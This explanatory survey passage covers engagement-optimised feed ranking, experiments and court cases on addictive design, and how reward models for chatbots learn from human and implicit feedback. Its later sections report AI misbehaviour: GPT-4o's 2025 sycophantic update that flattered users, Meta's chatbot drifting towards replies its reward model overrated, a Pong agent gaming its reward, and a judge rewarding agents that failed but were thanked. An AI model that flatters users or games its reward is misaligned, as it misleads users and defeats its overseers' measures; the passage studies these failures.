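Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, told Marketplace that people with a chronological Facebook feed spent some of the time they saved on Instagram. Frances Haugen, the former product manager who disclosed thousands of internal Facebook documents, objected to the study's timing. She told Stars and Stripes (2023) that by autumn 2020, thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed.

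A later experiment on X (formerly Twitter) supports the idea behind Haugen's objection. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises the results. Researchers randomly assigned active users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative, while switching from ranked to chronological had no comparable effect. Neither switch affected how much people disliked the opposing party. People had started following conservative activist accounts while on the ranked feed, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological one. Turning an algorithm off therefore doesn't undo its earlier effects, so the lack of any change in attitudes in 2020 is weaker evidence that ranking is harmless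 than it first appears.

Other researchers have tested different ranking rules. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested alternative algorithms on 9,386 adults recruited in 2024, including one built around content that challenges political stereotypes. Three of the ten outcomes chosen in advance changed significantly: polarisation (which fell), positive experiences on the platform, and active time. Mental health, another of the ten, did not. The Decoder, a technology news site, described a smaller experiment on X that also suggests ranking affects political hostility. In that experiment, researchers filtered hostile political posts out of 1,256 people's feeds.

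There is fairly good evidence that ranking by engagement gives people more angry political content than they say they want. But experiments have not yet shown that the ranking itself, as opposed to social media as a whole, makes people less happy.

### The platforms' reply

Platforms reply that they look at much more than clicks and time, and they had noticed the problem themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking a platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

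Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven platforms. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items, such as "Is this post worth your time?" A platform asks a small random sample of users, trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and uses the predictions in ranking. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political content cut views of misinformation by 12%.

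These predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Nearly everyone gives a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales. Answers also depend on wording, and people answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?"

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a less demanding use for surveys. A platform could ask people after a visit how satisfied they were, and compare their answers with the length of the visit. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish. The platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay. On the moreish feed in the example, users would have wanted to watch about 10 items but watched 19.

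Users could also state their preferences through settings, but on most platforms only a few percent do, and their choices depend heavily on the default. When Meta let people opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did so. When it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Treating these choices as preferences would give very different estimates of how many people want like counts hidden.

Platforms can also argue that serving users well is in their own interest over time. Facebook removed some of the terms that demote poor content, such as clickbait, for one group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube lost 0.5% of watch time in the three weeks after it demoted "trashy" videos, but had more than made up the loss by three months. These tests are good evidence that a platform shouldn't trust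 a two-week experiment on clicks, even if it cares only about traffic. They are weaker evidence about users' welfare, because they still measure only behaviour, even after two years. Several platforms also told the workshop that ranking by survey answers helps to keep users, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

Facebook made the best-known attempt to put well-being first in 2018, when it changed its ranking to promote "meaningful social interactions". It favoured posts likely to start conversations, especially among friends and family, and said this was better for people than passive scrolling. But a ranking system can't measure whether an interaction is meaningful. It can predict comments, replies and shares, which are behavioural proxies just as clicks and time spent are.

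Facebook then surveyed 100,000 people and compared those who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. General well-being was no different between the groups. With a sample that large, any direct effect on well-being must have been small. In another test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook rose by 0.5%. However, these tests can't detect effects that reach everyone, for instance if publishers start writing angrier posts to attract comments, because the comparison group sees those posts too.

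*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that the political share of people's feeds jumped immediately after the change and stayed high. The number of political posts barely changed, but the new ranking filtered out many low-engagement, non-political posts from Pages (the accounts of businesses, publishers and other organisations). In 2021, Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

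### Addictive design before courts and regulators

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for damage to the mental health of a young woman who says her addiction to their platforms began in childhood. A judge has since refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, and Meta has appealed, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In a second Los Angeles case, the plaintiffs allege that features such as endless scrolling kept them hooked and harmed their mental health, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*. Meta settled that case in late October, leaving Snap as the only defendant,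 according to Bell (2026), in *Meta settles another social media addiction case just before trial*. In the European Union, regulators have reached only preliminary findings, under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission issued the first in February, against TikTok's addictive design. TikTok called it "categorically false" and could face a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. Findings against Facebook and Instagram followed in July, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). On 6 November, the Commission addressed the use of implicit feedback itself. TikTok's "For You" feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, and the Commission warns in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You'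 feed in breach* that this can harm users when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

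## How do reward models for language models relate to learning from clicks?

Chatbot developers also train on people's preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score any answer, and the developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Learning a score from people's choices closely resembles Joachims's method for search, but that method has no counterpart to training the chatbot on the scores.

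### Two penalties for the same mistake

Both methods depend on d, the score of the preferred item minus the score of the other. The Ranking SVM penalises a pair when d is below 1, and the penalty is the shortfall, max(0, 1 − d). Reward models usually use −log σ(d) instead, where log is the natural logarithm and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns any number into a probability. RankNet, a neural network that Microsoft researchers described in 2005, had already used this penalty to learn to rank pages for search, though from human relevance ratings rather than clicks.

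| d | σ(d) | Ranking SVM penalty | RankNet and reward model penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 3.00 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 88% | 0 | 0.13 |

For bad mistakes, both penalties grow roughly in proportion to the size of the mistake. They differ more on pairs the model already ranks correctly. The Ranking SVM ignores a pair once the gap between its two scores reaches 1, while the other penalty never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

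The logarithm comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In its modern form, each item has a hidden score s, and

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ).

Minimising the sum of −log σ(d) means choosing the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. A gap of 2 then means an 88% chance that a person prefers the first item. In the Ranking SVM, the same gap means only that the pair is in the right order by more than the required margin.

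As in the Ranking SVM, anything that raises the scores of all answers to a prompt equally cancels out when those answers are compared. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a consequence of this for Meta's social chatbots. Engineers tried to find prompts that the chatbot handled badly by picking those whose answers had the lowest average reward. But comparisons within a prompt don't make scores comparable between prompts. Long conversations scored lower for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. The engineers switched to picking prompts whose answers differed most in score.

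### Descent or resemblance?

The shared mathematics might suggest that reward models descend from research on clicks, but the citations mostly lead elsewhere.

Research on learning from clicks extended from search to robots. In 2009, Yisong Yue and Joachims formulated interleaved comparisons as what they called the dueling bandits problem. A system repeatedly picks two rankings, uses clicks to decide which is better, and tries to find the best ranking without showing users too many bad ones. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), Jain, Wojcik, Joachims and colleagues worked on teaching a robot arm to move groceries at a checkout. The robot proposed a list of movements, and a person either clicked the first one that was better than the robot's top choice or took hold of the arm and corrected it. The algorithm then changed its weights by the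 difference between the feature vectors of the better movement and the robot's top choice.

In a footnote to their robot paper, Jain and colleagues compare correcting a robot with using a search engine, where users can rank results by clicking much more easily than they can supply the best page. They call their signal implicit feedback, although a person who corrects a robot on purpose is giving explicit feedback.

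Reward models come mainly from a separate field, preference-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, so somebody has to define the reward. An expert may be unable to define it for a swarm of robots but still be able to tell which of two demonstrations is better. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the expert says whether each new demonstration is better than the best one so far, and the algorithm fits a scoring function to the answers.

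The fitting problem has the same form as the Ranking SVM's, and Akrour and colleagues call it "standard preference learning". Research on online recommendation also partly inspired their method for choosing which demonstration to show next, so the two fields had some contact.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the approach up to large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices using −log σ(d), but assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This limits the penalty for any pair to about 3, so one careless answer can't dominate training. The researchers also trained a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than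 an hour.

Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues', and they credit the penalty to Bradley and Terry. They do not cite Joachims, Yue or Jain. A 2019 survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, also presents their work as an extension of earlier preference-based reinforcement learning.

Reward models therefore seem to share an origin with click-trained rankers rather than derive from them. Citations are an incomplete record of influence, because people stop crediting a technique once it becomes standard. But the most important step for language models, training a system against a learned score, came from reinforcement learning.

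### Writing new answers to raise the score

Reward models usually learn from people asked to compare two options. Annotators see both, so developers don't have to guess whether they noticed the one they didn't choose. Christiano and colleagues also let contractors declare a tie or say they couldn't compare the clips, judgments that a click log doesn't record.

Even deliberate comparisons are noisy. Meta had three annotators judge which of two chatbot replies was more engaging. A reward model trained on such judgments matched single annotators' verdicts about 60% of the time, barely up from 59% before training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to 71%.

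A larger difference is in how the scores are used. A search engine only reorders existing pages, though publishers may write pages to rank higher. A language model writes new text, and training pushes it towards whatever the reward model overrates, including text unlike anything the annotators saw.

Christiano and colleagues found a simple example in the video game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Collecting new comparisons as the system's behaviour changes helps to prevent this. Developers also commonly penalise the model for drifting too far from an earlier version. Joachims similarly used artificial preferences to keep his search engine's learned ranking close to rankings that already worked.

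### Meta optimises its chatbots for engagement

Annotators are expensive, and chatbot companies already have logs of what millions of users did. Meta used both annotators and logs to improve the chatbot characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, which Nie and colleagues divide into breadth (roughly, how often users engaged at all during a test week) and depth (how much those who engaged did so).

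Meta trained its main reward model on annotators' choices. It also trained predictors of what users would do, including whether they would continue the conversation within 10 minutes (implicit feedback) and whether they would give a thumbs-up (explicit feedback). In a small study, both predictors largely agreed with the main reward model about which versions of the chatbot were better, but Nie and colleagues found them unsuitable for direct optimisation.

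Thumbs-up data has a kind of position bias, because reactions depend on where a reply comes in the conversation, much as clicks depend on where a result appears on the page. Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and then reward the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favours long answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up as they leave, when thanks and flattering goodbyes are common, so a chatbot trained to maximise predicted thumbs-ups could learn to flatter people. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a predictor can do well by recognising the activity without assessing the reply. It can also credit the latest reply for a good mood that earlier replies created.

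Meta therefore used these two predictors only to help rank candidate replies when choosing training examples, which makes the model less likely to learn to exploit their weaknesses.

The main reward model had weaknesses too. When a new version of the chatbot was successful, the reward model typically preferred its replies to the old version's 50–65% of the time. For version 12, this win rate rose to 70.7% on user traffic, but in a test on real users depth fell by 2.9% and breadth rose by only 0.05%. The win rate was only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing, and emoji use had risen sharply. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Those thresholds rest heavily on one failure, but it is a clear example of a proxy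 improving while what it was meant to measure got slightly worse.

The other seven versions that Meta tested after launch all increased engagement. Version 14, for example, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

It is much less clear whether users were better off. Nie and colleagues mention well-being as one focus of the product, but their results cover engagement, how well the chatbot stayed in character, needless refusals, and the style and tone of its replies. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, but this measures the chatbot's tone rather than the user's mood. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for longer may be enjoying it, or may be lonely and finding it hard to stop, and depth rises in either case. Each test also lasted only seven days, and Facebook and YouTube had both seen effects on engagement reverse over months or years.

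### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

Explicit feedback can cause similar problems. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, a trial with a small number of users had looked positive, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

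OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the episode how much of the damage the thumbs data did. It does suggest that a signal isn't safe to optimise merely because people give it on purpose. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1–3% of users give this kind of feedback. Those users are usually reacting to an answer they have just read, before they can find out whether its advice was any good.

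### What an uncopied answer means

Chatbot users rarely click on links, so researchers have looked for other behaviour to learn from. One candidate is copying. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, model it as

P(copy) = P(the user likes the answer) × P(the user is inclined to act).

In the examination model of clicks, a user clicks a result only if they look at it and find it relevant. Similarly, a user responds to a language model's answer with an action such as copying only if they are inclined to take that action and find the answer good. People often copy good factual answers but seldom copy good replies in casual conversation, so an uncopied answer isn't necessarily bad.

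Suppose the current estimates for an answer are a 60% chance that a user likes it and a 25% chance that the user is inclined to act. Out of 100 users, 15 would then copy the answer. Of the 85 who wouldn't, 45 would still like it, or 53%. The method, ImplicitRM, therefore treats an uncopied answer as 53% liked and 47% disliked, updates both estimates and repeats the calculation. It draws directly on earlier work on implicit feedback, since Wang and colleagues adapted one of their theorems from research on recommender systems.

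On three datasets of human preferences, the method explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true preferences. A model that counted every uncopied answer as bad explained 12%, 15% and 55%, and the best rival methods explained 28%, 48% and 75%.

However, Wang and colleagues simulated the copying by generating copies from explicit ratings with the same formula that the method assumes. Corrections for position bias also worked very well in simulation, but made little difference on Baidu's real logs. The formula also assumes that a copy always means approval, though someone might copy a wrong answer to complain about it.

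A copy rate alone can't separate the two factors, just as a click rate can't. Swapping ranks isn't an option either, because a chatbot's answer has no rank. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of these hidden states are correct, but researchers couldn't verify those probabilities from real copying data alone.

### Watching people read

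Chang and colleagues studied mouse movements and gaze, which nearly every reader produces. They paid crowdworkers to question chatbots about topics from Wikipedia while a website recorded both, using a webcam to track gaze. For 695 pairs of answers, reward models that used only the text predicted the worker's preference about 55% of the time. A model that used mouse and gaze data reached 64%, and one without the gaze data reached 63%. Mouse data helped most with long answers, because people have to scroll through them. Workers tended to spend more time on answers they liked and to read more of them, so the mouse and gaze data are partly a more detailed measure of dwell time.

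The 64% accuracy is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the pairs they later tested the model on. With all features included, accuracy was 61%, which is still a real improvement.

The more serious limitation is that the model can't score an answer until somebody has read it. An ordinary reward model can score thousands of drafts that nobody will read, and reinforcement learning depends on that. Chang and colleagues avoided the problem by predicting preferences for answers that workers had already read, then training eight small language models directly on the predictions. An AI judge scored the models' answers on a ten-point scale. Training raised the scores by 0.35 points when the predictions came from mouse data and by 0.12 points when they came from the text alone. Training on the workers' stated preferences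 raised them by only 0.11 points, though with a slightly different training method.

### Complaints and thanks

Users also give feedback through their replies. Someone who replies "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" shows that the first plot was not good enough. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that more than half of users' messages in the later turns of long conversations contained feedback, most of it negative.

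Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. In logs from a chatbot comparison site, some users praised a model for harmful answers it should have refused to give, so Liu and colleagues focused on complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that users had criticised, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. These are the results for one of the smaller models, Vicuna-7B, trained on everyday conversations with ChatGPT models. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer, harder requests. Higher scores are better on both.

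| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Towards praised answers and away from criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Random answers, rewritten from scratch | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of complaints gave the best result on the easy test and the worst on the hard one, WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow these requests less closely. On WildBench, imitating a stronger model's answers to random prompts worked better than any method that used the feedback.

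*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examined what happens when such learning continues for weeks. Very small language models worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one setup, a separate model picked those attempts based on the reactions of simulated users. One simulated shopper in an online shop thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left, although it had bought nothing, and the judging model gave that reaction its top score. Three of the five runs with this judge collapsed after the first night's training.

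Kongsilp then built a stricter judge, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five runs stayed close to those trained on the true outcomes, but they then declined, apparently because clear verdicts were too scarce to learn from. The stricter judge also failed on a customer-service test in which customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their request. It interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it selected for training, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.
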